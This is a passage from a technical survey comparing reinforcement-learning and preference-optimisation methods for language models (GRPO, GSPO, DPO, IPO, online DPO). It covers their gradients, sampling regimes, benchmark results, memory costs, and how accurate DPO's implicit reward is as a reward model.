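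GSPO trained the same model stably without this workaround. The team's curves also show it doing better than GRPO on mathematics and programming benchmarks with equal computation. Clipping excluded about a hundred times as many tokens in GSPO as in GRPO, yet GSPO learned faster. The team used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

GSPO's clipping limits were only 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, but the ratio is an average per token, so even these limits allow a large change in the probability of a whole answer. At a ratio of 1.0004, a 1,000-token answer has become about 1.5 times as likely.

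The narrow range suggests that GSPO works by excluding some answers from the update rather than by weighting the rest. Any ratio within the limits is practically 1, so multiplying by it hardly changes the update. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this on the same type of model by removing the weight and keeping only the clipping. The reward curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped.

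*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) takes a related approach and reports that it remained stable on a small mixture-of-experts model where GRPO collapsed after about 250 steps. None of this would have mattered in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, which took one step per batch, whereas Zheng and colleagues took four.

The methods so far differ from GRPO in separate parts of the update:

| Method | Length | Standard deviation | Groups with equal scores | Ratio |
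|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (original) | Divides by each answer's length | Divides | Stay in the batch | Per token |
| Dr. GRPO | Divides by a constant | Does not divide | Stay in the batch | Per token |
| DAPO | Divides by the group's total length | Divides | Replaced | Per token, higher upper limit |
| GSPO | Averages over each answer's tokens | Divides | Stay in the batch | Per answer |

### The common gradient with DPO

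*DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of several training methods in one form:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{J}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}c(x,y,t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

The methods differ in where the answers come from, what judges them, and the coefficient $c$, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers each token's probability. In supervised fine-tuning, $c$ is 1 for every token. In PPO, it is the advantage from the critic, and in GRPO, it is the group-based advantage plus the small KL term. In DPO, $c$ is positive for the chosen answer and negative for the rejected one, and its size is the weight from the DPO gradient.

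This comparison averages the log-ratios over each answer's tokens, whereas Rafailov and colleagues sum them in standard DPO. The form above is therefore a length-normalised version of DPO.

The similarity is clearest with two answers, one scored 1 and the other 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Leaving out length, clipping and the KL penalty, the two gradients that training follows are

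$$\text{GRPO: }\;\tfrac12\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

$$\text{DPO: }\;\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

where $m$ is the log-ratio margin. Both raise the better answer and lower the worse one, along the same direction.

Larger groups behave like a set of such pairs. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves this for K-GRPO, its version of GRPO with groups of $K$ attempts at a task. With $a$ successes and $b$ failures, the update is $\sqrt{ab}/K$ times the average push over all $a\times b$ success-failure pairs. The group with two correct answers in eight acts like 12 preference pairs with a joint weight of $\sqrt{12}/8$, or 0.43. The theorem assumes right-or-wrong scores and no clipping.

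In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) use this connection to argue that GRPO works more because it contrasts correct and wrong answers than because a large group gives an accurate baseline, which is the usual explanation. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt have much in common, and so do their gradients, so subtracting one gradient from the other cancels part of the shared noise. If the correlation between the gradients is 0.8 and the subtraction uses the best possible weight, 36% of the variance remains.

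If this is right, a group of two answers should be enough. Wu and colleagues call this version 2-GRPO. In effect, it combines DPO's pairwise contrast with GRPO's fresh samples. Pairs with equal scores provide no training signal.

2-GRPO compares only two answers at a time, but averaging over many pairs still provides a useful baseline. A correct answer gets +1 if its partner is wrong, which happens with probability $1-p$, and 0 otherwise, so its average advantage is $1-p$. By the same reasoning, a wrong answer's average advantage is $-p$. These are the advantages Dr. GRPO would give in a large group. 2-GRPO therefore avoids the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions, even though it still divides by the standard deviation.

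Wu and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics questions, sampling either two or 16 answers per question. Training with two answers (2-GRPO) kept 98.1% of the performance reached with 16, using 12.5% of the sampled answers and 21% of the training time. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 75.2% on the MATH-500 benchmark after 2.4 hours with two answers, compared with 75.9% after 9.3 hours with 16.

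The 98.1% includes the accuracy the models had before training. 2-GRPO achieved about 94% of 16-GRPO's improvement in average accuracy across all the models and benchmarks. The loss is small but fairly consistent, as 2-GRPO scored lower than 16-GRPO in 19 of the 25 comparisons. The largest drop in average accuracy was 4.9 points.

Hard questions are the obvious weakness of 2-GRPO. At a success rate of 5%, only 9.5% of pairs contain one correct and one wrong answer, compared with 56% of groups of 16. Wu and colleagues reply that eight pairs take as much compute as one group of 16 and are about as likely to include a useful contrast. The likelihoods are close at this success rate (55% against 56%). In their main experiment, however, 2-GRPO sampled 150,000 answers in total and 16-GRPO sampled 1.2 million, so 2-GRPO did not get eight pairs for each group of 16.

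*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends groups of two for questions that the policy solves 30 to 70% of the time and larger groups for hard ones. In a longer run on MATH, Wu and colleagues replaced uninformative pairs by resampling, as DAPO does, and 2-GRPO then overtook 16-GRPO in less time.

### Where the likeness ends

Wu and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO "optimize the same underlying objective", but the algebra supports a weaker claim. Two methods that push the policy along the same pairwise directions can still change it differently if they weight the pairs differently. Suppose one pair pushes a parameter up by 1 and another pushes it down by 1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the parameter rises by 0.2, and with the weights swapped, it falls by 0.2.

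The weights do differ systematically. DPO's shrinks as the margin grows, while GRPO's depends on the scores in the group and ignores the margin. If the policy keeps producing both correct and wrong answers to a question, the push continues at full strength, and only clipping and the separate KL penalty restrain it. When the policy gives only correct answers, the push stops. DPO would continue to widen the margin on a stored pair whose labels all agree, even if the policy no longer wrote anything like the rejected answer. (IPO is further from GRPO, since its push reverses once the margin passes the target.)

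The methods also have different optima. When GRPO uses a verifier and no KL penalty, the optimal policy always answers correctly, regardless of the reference policy. DPO's optimum depends on the reference policy and β whenever the data contain labels in both directions.

The likeness is also weaker when scores come from a reward model. It still holds in a group of two, where any difference in scores becomes +1 and −1, so scores of 9 and 1 have the same effect as scores of 2.01 and 2.00. The group then shows only which answer the reward model scored higher, much as a DPO pair shows only which answer a labeller preferred. In larger groups, the distances between scores affect the update, which no longer reduces to equally weighted pairs of winners and losers. Wu and colleagues limit their analysis to right-or-wrong scores and leave continuous ones to future work.

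GRPO can correct a bad update because it samples from the current policy. Likelihood displacement can begin the same way under DPO and GRPO, because a single pair of answers pushes the policy in the same direction. Suppose this push shifts probability to a third, much worse answer. If the dataset doesn't contain that answer, DPO can't correct the mistake. Under GRPO, the policy starts to produce the bad answer, the scorer gives it a low score, and later updates make it less likely. Unlike DPO, GRPO needs a scorer for every new answer, and the correction is only as good as that scorer.

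## Fixed preference pairs against freshly sampled answers

GRPO and ordinary DPO differ in both the loss and the source of the training answers, so if GRPO scores higher, either difference could be the reason. But the DPO loss doesn't require stored answers. In *online DPO*, a developer samples new answers during training, uses an automatic scorer to pick a better and a worse one, and applies the DPO loss to that pair. Researchers can therefore change the sampling while keeping the loss.

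### Varying the sampling and the loss separately

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used this approach with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained one copy of the model, generated answers with a second, and varied how often they copied the trained weights to the second. In online training, they did this after every step. In offline training, they never did, so all the answers came from the starting model. In *semi-online* training, they did it every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

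One group of models trained on mathematics problems from the NuminaMath collection, and a verifier checked their final answers. Another trained on 1,000 requests that users had sent to ChatGPT, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the answers. For DPO, each mathematics pair contained a random correct answer and a random wrong one, while each pair for the ChatGPT requests contained the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The offline and online runs used the same scorers, so the source of the labels doesn't explain the gap between their results.

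The first three columns give the percentage of correct answers on mathematics tests. The last two give scores on instruction-following benchmarks in which a judge model compares answers.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
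| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Moving from offline to online sampling with the same DPO loss added 5 points on Math500, 12 on Arena-Hard and 30 on AlpacaEval 2. Moving from online DPO to GRPO made almost no difference in mathematics. On instruction following, online DPO led by 8 points on one benchmark and GRPO by 4 on the other. In these experiments, fresh answers mattered more than the choice of loss. In mathematics, updating the model that generated the answers once every 100 steps worked as well as updating it after every step, so the answers didn't have to be completely fresh.

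The mathematics comparison is confounded because the online and semi-online DPO runs periodically replaced the reference policy with a newer version of the model, while the offline run kept the original. Some of the 5-point gap may therefore come from a looser constraint rather than from sampling. Without these replacements, online DPO on mathematics was prone to collapse into very short answers. The instruction-following runs all kept the original reference policy and the same β for DPO, so their larger gap is better evidence for the effect of sampling.

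Lanchantin and colleagues also tried averaging the online DPO loss over every pair of a correct and a wrong answer in a group, and adding this loss to GRPO's. Neither change made a substantial difference. A supervised term on the chosen answers didn't help either, apparently because the probability of those answers didn't fall much. Such a fall, called likelihood displacement, was thus a smaller problem here than in offline training, where Razin and colleagues had countered it with a supervised term.

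The researchers did not run GRPO offline because the theory behind its update doesn't clearly extend to old samples. The results therefore show how fresh answers affect DPO, but not how much worse GRPO would perform without them.

### Online DPO and online IPO

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes online DPO as a loop. The current policy generates several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, the best and worst become a preference pair, and the DPO loss updates the policy, which then generates new answers for the next step. Online DPO needs no critic, but it does need a scorer to label each new pair. In mathematics, the scorer can be a verifier. For open-ended requests, it can be a reward model or, as in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a judge model. Online DPO therefore loses one of the main attractions of the original method, which is that it needs no separate scorer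 during training.

Online IPO works similarly. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* describes a version in which the current policy generates two answers and a trained *preference model* estimates the probability $p$ that a person would prefer the first. The loss includes the pair in both orders, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$. As with real labels in both directions, a strong preference leads to a larger margin than a weak one. This answers Rho's objection to IPO's single target if the preference model's probabilities are accurate.

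Fresh sampling also changes IPO's optimum. An answer's win rate is now measured against the policy itself instead of the source of the dataset, so the solution has to satisfy

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

with $\pi$ on both sides. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, each of which earns its win rate minus a KL penalty. Neither can do better by changing alone. Online IPO can also tell good answers apart better than offline IPO with a weak dataset, because the policy's own answers become harder to beat as it improves.

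A variant, IPO-MD (for "mirror descent"), samples answers from a mixture of the current and reference policies, with probability proportional to $\pi^{1-\alpha}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha}$. With α = 0 it is online IPO, and with α = 1 all answers come from the reference policy. Sampling whole answers from this mixture isn't feasible, so the implementation mixes the two models' scores one token at a time.

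The researchers tested these methods on news summaries with a 770-million-parameter policy, a 3-billion-parameter preference model and PaLM 2 as the judge. PaLM 2 preferred online IPO's summaries to online DPO's 61% of the time, with a standard deviation of 4 points across comparisons between three training runs of each. So the loss can matter even when both methods use fresh answers, at least for a small model on one task. Online IPO and IPO-MD were about equal. Online IPO also won 79% of comparisons with a simple policy-gradient method, but that figure favours IPO because the researchers fixed the policy-gradient model first, then chose the other methods' settings and stopping points by how well they did against it.

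### DPO against PPO and GRPO

Several groups compared offline DPO with PPO and other online methods in 2024. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, by Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), cites several studies in which online training did better, including *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* by Xu and others and a study by Tang and others of the gap between online and offline methods. Tang and others concluded that the key factor was feedback on the policy's own answers. Xu and others pointed to gaps in the fixed data's coverage, but their comparison of offline DPO with PPO changed both the loss and the sampling. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and others tried to separate the effects of data, training procedure and loss.

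*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports a larger comparison that used one codebase and one family of models, Qwen 2.5. Li trained the models on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. On that test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 31.2% and reached 58.0% with GRPO, 54.4% with supervised training on reference solutions, 52.2% with IPO and 49.1% with DPO. GRPO's advantage over DPO nearly disappeared on the harder MATH problems, where the same two models scored 26.6% and 26.5%.

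Li attributes GRPO's 9-point lead over DPO to online training, but the two runs also used different losses. Li suggests that the choice of algorithm matters mostly where answers must follow a strict format. Strict formatting doesn't seem to explain DPO's lower score here, because the score stayed at about 50% under more lenient marking.

Model size changed the ranking. At half a billion parameters, GRPO scored 32.5%, below DPO's 34.0% and IPO's 34.5%. According to Li, GRPO ranked higher with the larger model because that model produced enough correct solutions to learn from. Li did not run GRPO on the 3- or 7-billion-parameter models. The order of DPO and IPO also changed, with IPO 3 points ahead at 1.5 billion parameters and DPO 2.5 points ahead at 7 billion. In a separate test of 20 DPO-style losses, with five runs each, none beat the original DPO by a statistically significant amount.

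Fixed pairs can also contain good answers that the policy would rarely write. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to follow a supplied text even when it contradicts what they learned in pretraining. DPO brought large gains, while no GRPO recipe helped reliably. The paper limits this finding to starting models that rarely produce the wanted answer. If a policy gives that answer 1% of the time, less than 8% of groups of eight will contain it. GRPO can reinforce the answer only in those groups, while DPO trains on it in every preference pair.

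In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DPO also did slightly better than GRPO at training a model to write plans for another system, with a success rate of 21% compared with 18%. The paper suggests that choosing between plans suits a pairwise loss.

*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO outside language modelling, training a model to predict the structure of one protein. Both methods used the same loss, but offline DPO learned from labels on the starting model's predictions, while online DPO learned from labels on the model's predictions as it improved. With 100 evaluations, the two had about equal TM-scores, where 1 is a perfect match. With 1,000, online DPO reached 0.71. Offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every number of evaluations tested.

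### Why fresh answers might help

In many of these experiments, online training adds information that the original data didn't contain, such as whether a new solution passes a verifier's check. Swamy and colleagues studied a more puzzling case, in which the reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO. Sampling can't create new human judgements, and a reward model can only lose information from its training data. They prove that if the policy and the reward model can express the same set of reward functions, and some further assumptions hold, exact training leads to the same result with or without a reward model. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for online DPO when both methods receive the same new comparisons.

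Practice didn't match the theory when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on comparisons of Reddit summaries. Offline DPO used the human comparisons directly. For online DPO, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Both versions used the same loss, starting model and number of training steps, but the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher.

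Swamy and colleagues use "online" differently from Lanchantin and colleagues. In the basic version, all 25 summaries came from the starting policy, a setup Lanchantin and colleagues would call offline. Swamy and colleagues thus measured the benefit of replacing other models' answers with the policy's own, while Lanchantin and colleagues measured the further benefit of updating those answers as the policy changes.

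The simplest explanation is that a fixed dataset contains too few of the answers the policy comes to write. DPO widens the margin between two stored answers, but the probabilities of all other answers can drift. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) shows this in a model that turns requests about sound into equaliser settings. With a low β, offline DPO often broke the required output format. GRPO kept to the format 100% of the time, even with β = 0, because every badly formatted answer it sampled received a reward of −1.

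Swamy and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO should limit the drift, but in earlier work it had not fully closed the gap. Their online and offline runs also used the same form of regularisation.

One of their experiments nevertheless fits the coverage explanation well. They built a new dataset from the starting policy's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Offline DPO on this dataset did about as well as online DPO from the same starting policy. Another round of training on new samples from the policy that offline DPO produced still improved it, so fresh answers helped only once the policy had moved away from the stored ones.

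Coverage also depends on which pairs a dataset contains. Han (*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, 2026) proves that the choice of pairs to label affects how far a DPO-trained policy falls short of the best one. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) finds that sampling from the current policy improves DPO. It also gives a way to choose comparisons before training that guarantees convergence in two rounds. A well-designed fixed dataset could therefore recover part of the benefit of sampling from the current policy.

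Swamy and colleagues favour another explanation, that judging a summary is easier than writing one. The reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and the second stage is limited to policies that do well under that rule. DPO has to use the same data to find a good policy among all possible ones. To support this explanation, they showed that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one of the policy's size. They also nearly tripled the number of prompts in online training and saw almost no improvement, which counts against the idea that extra samples merely make the optimisation easier.

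If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging an answer is as hard as writing one. Two experiments tested this. In the first, the summaries were two words long, and online training added only about 1 point. In the second, quality was measured by ROUGE-L, which counts the words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference, and online training added nothing.

Both results match the prediction, but neither rules out coverage as the explanation. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to predict how closely a summary matched a reference that wasn't in its input. If its scores were inaccurate, fresh answers would not have helped under either explanation.

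**What the models can represent.** Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, consider reward models and policies that may be unable to represent the ideal solution. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation and compare DPO with the classic pipeline:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
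| Policy can represent the optimal policy | Both reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | Classic pipeline is at least as good, and online DPO may not close the gap | Either can win; if both have the same limits they tie, and online DPO can beat both |

The classic pipeline does better in the lower left because it can learn the true reward and then search for the best available policy. DPO fits preference probabilities, and the policy that fits them best doesn't always earn the most reward. In the upper right, the classic pipeline trains its policy on a distorted reward, which DPO avoids.

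Shi and colleagues also construct a case in which both models are adequate but data are limited to $n$ comparisons. The true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ possible features. DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model fitted to use few features can reduce its error to about $k\log d/n$. With 1,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 10,000 comparisons, these are 0.1 and 0.007, leaving out constants. However, the 0.007 requires an estimator with a hard limit on the number of features. For a more common estimator that only penalises large weights, the bound is the square root of that figure, or 0.08, which is hardly better than DPO's. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, caution that these results rest on stylised constructions and don't show that learning a reward first is better in general.

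### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A direct test would vary the answers and the labels independently. Researchers could run DPO on stored answers and on fresh ones, labelling each set once with human judgements and once with a reward model trained on the original comparisons. If the reward model's labels closed the gap on the stored answers, the advantage would come from the scorer. Coverage would be the better explanation if only fresh answers closed the gap, with either kind of label. Both could also contribute, since fresh answers show the policy's current mistakes but help only if the scorer rates those mistakes lower.

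Varying the amount of training data could test the third explanation. Gaps due to poor coverage or a hard learning problem should shrink as the dataset grows, but a policy that can't represent the optimum will fall short no matter how many comparisons it is trained on. Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of their dataset and found a roughly constant gap. They don't regard this as evidence against their explanation, because even the full dataset may be far too small for DPO to learn everything it needs.

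In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO roughly matched GRPO, which optimises the reward directly. If limits on what the policy can represent were the main problem, online DPO could still have trailed GRPO. The result therefore suggests that such limits weren't the main reason for offline DPO's lower scores there.

### Memory and computation

A network in training takes much more memory than a frozen one because it needs room for gradients and the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter for a network in training and 2 for a frozen one. The table applies these figures to networks of 8 billion parameters. The results are estimates that leave out the memory for processing text and for any extra copy of the policy used to generate answers.

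| Method | In training | Frozen | New answers per prompt | Estimated memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, critic | Reference policy, reward model | One or more | 288 GB |
| Offline DPO or IPO | Policy | Reference policy | None | 144 GB |
| Online DPO or IPO | Policy | Reference policy, reward or preference model | Two or more | 160 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference policy, reward model | Usually 4 to 64 | 160 GB |
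| GRPO with a verifier and no KL penalty | Policy | None | Usually 4 to 64 | 128 GB |

The critic accounts for most of PPO's extra memory. Offline DPO can also drop to 128 GB by computing the reference policy's log-probabilities before training. Online DPO can't do this because it samples its answers during training.

Lanchantin and colleagues note that online DPO uses less memory than GRPO in the training step, because it updates the policy on two answers per prompt while GRPO uses the whole group. Online DPO may still have to generate many candidates to find those two; Swamy and colleagues generated 25. Larger groups don't always improve GRPO's results. On Math500, GRPO scored 55.7% with four answers per prompt, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with 12.

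Generating answers during training made GRPO use far more computation than DPO in Li's experiments. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the GRPO run took about 84 minutes on two H100 GPUs, or 2.8 GPU-hours, while DPO took 20 minutes on one, or 0.33 GPU-hours. GRPO scored 9 points higher on GSM8K but used more than eight times as many GPU-hours. For the half-billion-parameter model, GRPO used 6.1 GPU-hours to DPO's 0.07 and scored lower. Li's DPO run on the 7-billion-parameter model fitted on a single 80 GB GPU because it used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

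Older figures for PPO show a similar pattern. *Large Language Models* (2026) lists 60 petaflop/s-days for PPO and 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning, a twelvefold difference. A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at $10^{15}$ operations per second. Google DeepMind's online IPO and DPO experiments used 16 TPU chips per run, and its offline ones used eight.

Semi-online training can reduce the time lost to generation. If the model that generates answers gets new weights only every 100 steps, it can produce the answers for all 100 steps in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues expect this to matter most for large models, where generation takes a lot of compute. The best interval depends on the task. Updating the generating model every 100 steps worked in mathematics but was unstable in their instruction-following setup, where 32 steps already covered the whole dataset.

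## How well a DPO-trained model works as a reward model

DPO trains a policy, but the policy's implicit reward also scores any answer to a prompt. If that score were accurate enough, a developer could use it to label new pairs of answers, choose among sampled answers or compare other models, without training a separate reward model. In experiments, the score's accuracy depends on how the new text differs from the training data.

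### Two scores from the same base model

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare the two kinds of score under matched conditions: the same starting model, preference pairs and Bradley–Terry loss. Only the last step of the calculation differs. In both cases the network turns the prompt and the answer into a hidden embedding, also called a hidden representation and written $h_{x,y}$. A separate reward model multiplies the final vector by a learned vector $u$, called a linear head:

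$$r(x,y)=\langle u,\,h_{x,y}\rangle$$

The implicit reward keeps the layer that predicts the next token. It adds up how much more probable each token of the answer is under the policy than under the reference policy:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The linear head sees only a summary of the whole text, while the log-ratio depends directly on which words the answer uses.

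### What it takes to score another model's text

A DPO-trained policy can score text from any source, because the formula doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer. The developer encodes the text with the policy's tokeniser, runs it through the policy and the reference policy, and subtracts the reference policy's log-probabilities from the policy's. The two models need the same tokeniser for the log-ratios to line up token by token, and they have it when the reference policy is the model from which DPO started. Computing the implicit reward requires both models, so someone who downloads only the finished policy can't do it.

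Running two models also takes more memory and time. At 2 bytes per parameter, a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model takes 16 GB, while a policy and reference model of that size take 32 GB together. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured the time needed to sample several solutions to mathematics problems and score them. The second model doubled the scoring time. This raised the total time by 50% when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, but by only 10% when a 70-billion-parameter model did, because writing then took most of the time.

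They also tried leaving out the reference policy when choosing among solutions, and accuracy hardly changed. Their scorer started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training, and its log-probabilities alone were a fairly good guide to correctness. Leaving out the reference policy is riskier for ordinary preference data, because the score is then just the answer's log-probability, which often favours the rejected answer, as Chen and colleagues found when they measured ranking accuracy.

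Scores for different prompts are not comparable either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states formally that the implicit reward recovers an underlying reward only up to a term that depends on the prompt. In the earlier three-answer example with β = 0.1, an answer with a true reward of 0.3 had an implicit reward of 0.177, because the reference policy usually wrote something worse. If every answer to another prompt also had a true reward of 0.3, the optimal policy would equal the reference policy and all the implicit rewards would be 0. The implicit reward measures an answer against what the reference policy tends to write for that prompt, so a single cut-off between 0 and 0.177 would accept the first answer and reject the equally good answers to the other prompt.

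The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix a zero point for a separate reward model either, but that model can learn one from additional labels. Additional labels can't set the zero point of DPO's implicit reward freely, because the policy's probabilities have to add up to 1 for every prompt.

β multiplies every score, so it doesn't affect the ranking of answers under one policy, but it puts policies trained with different values on different scales. A developer who wants a fixed standard also has to freeze a copy of the policy, since further training would change the scores.

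### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran the first systematic comparison of how accurate the two kinds of score are on new data. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on one of three preference datasets, then measured how often each score ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one, both on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on pairs from five other datasets.

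On data similar to the training data, the DPO model's implicit reward and the separate reward model were about equally accurate, with the separate model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the separate model was ahead in more than 90%. The implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most.

Lin and colleagues also tested the effects of new prompts and new answers separately. They changed the prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. They changed the answers by keeping the prompts from UltraFeedback, a set of general requests, and having two versions of Llama-3-8B write new answers, which GPT-4 then compared. The implicit reward did worse than the separate reward model in both tests.

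A difference of a few points in accuracy can matter more when the scores are used as training labels. *Iterative DPO* works like online DPO, but collects and labels a whole batch of new pairs before each round of training. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds with Gemma-2B, labeling the pairs with either a separate reward model or the implicit reward from the first DPO run, both learned from the same preference data. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, adjusted for answer length.

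| Scorer | Before DPO | After first DPO run | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The extra rounds added 3.8 points with the separate reward model and 1.0 with the implicit reward. A policy can therefore improve a little by labelling its own answers, but in this experiment the gain was more than three times as large with a separate reward model. The result comes from one small model and one benchmark.

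*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the implicit reward to choose which existing preference pairs to train on, an easier task. Those pairs already have labels, so a scoring error can change which pairs are selected but doesn't reverse a label.

### Verifying an answer without being able to write it

One explanation for the implicit reward's weakness is that the same network has to do two jobs. Raising an answer's implicit reward means raising its probability relative to the reference policy, so the model seems to have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. If writing them is harder, the model should be worse at recognising them. Swamy and colleagues give a similar explanation for why DPO-trained policies trail those trained with a reward model.

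Razin, Lin and colleagues prove that the argument fails for reward accuracy. They start with any reference policy, multiply the probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Every correct answer then has an implicit reward δ higher than every wrong one, so the new policy is perfectly accurate as a reward model. But its chance of writing a correct answer is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference policy's, or about 2.7 times when δ and β are both 0.1. If the reference policy solved a problem once in a billion attempts, the new policy would still need hundreds of millions of attempts on average.

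One experiment used the task of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. Each prompt described a network of 10 points, the chosen answer was a valid cycle, and the rejected answer was an ordering of the points that didn't form one. After Pythia-1B was trained with DPO on 1,000 such pairs, its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. The same DPO-trained model never produced a valid cycle when given one attempt at each training and test prompt.

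The result concerns how accurately the reward ranks answers, whereas Swamy and colleagues were explaining the quality of the policy. Razin, Lin and colleagues accept that the difference between writing answers and judging them may still matter for policy quality.

### Why different wording causes errors

Razin, Lin and colleagues' own explanation comes from what a training step does to answers outside the training pair. Suppose the step uses prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, and consider another prompt $x'$ with answer $y'$. If the hidden representations stay fixed and only the last layer learns, the separate reward model's score for the new answer changes by

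$$\Delta r(x',y')=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{x',y'},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate and $g$ is a weight between 0 and 1, like the one in the DPO gradient. The score rises if the new answer's representation is more like that of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one. The answer's words matter only through this representation. Since language models tend to represent sentences with similar meanings similarly, training on "yes" can raise the score of "certainly" even if "certainly" never appears in the data.

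The formula for the implicit reward is longer because it compares every token of the new answer with every token of the two training answers. Each comparison has a coefficient that depends on the two tokens. When a token matches one in the chosen answer, the coefficient is positive, and similar contexts raise the new answer's reward. When the tokens differ but each would have been a likely choice in the other's place, the coefficient is usually negative. This is often the case for near-synonyms, so raising the reward of one can lower the reward of the other.

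A made-up case with four one-word answers shows the reason. Suppose the policy gives "Yes" a probability of 0.4, "Certainly" 0.25, "No" 0.2 and "Nope" 0.15. A small training step on "Yes" over "No" raises the raw score of "Yes" by 0.1 and lowers that of "No" by 0.1. The raw scores of the other two words don't change, but all four probabilities must still add up to 1. "Yes" gains more probability than "No" loses, so the log-probabilities of "Certainly" and "Nope" both fall by about 0.02. The step therefore lowers the implicit rewards of "Certainly", a good paraphrase, and "Nope", a bad one, by exactly the same amount, and the difference between them doesn't change.

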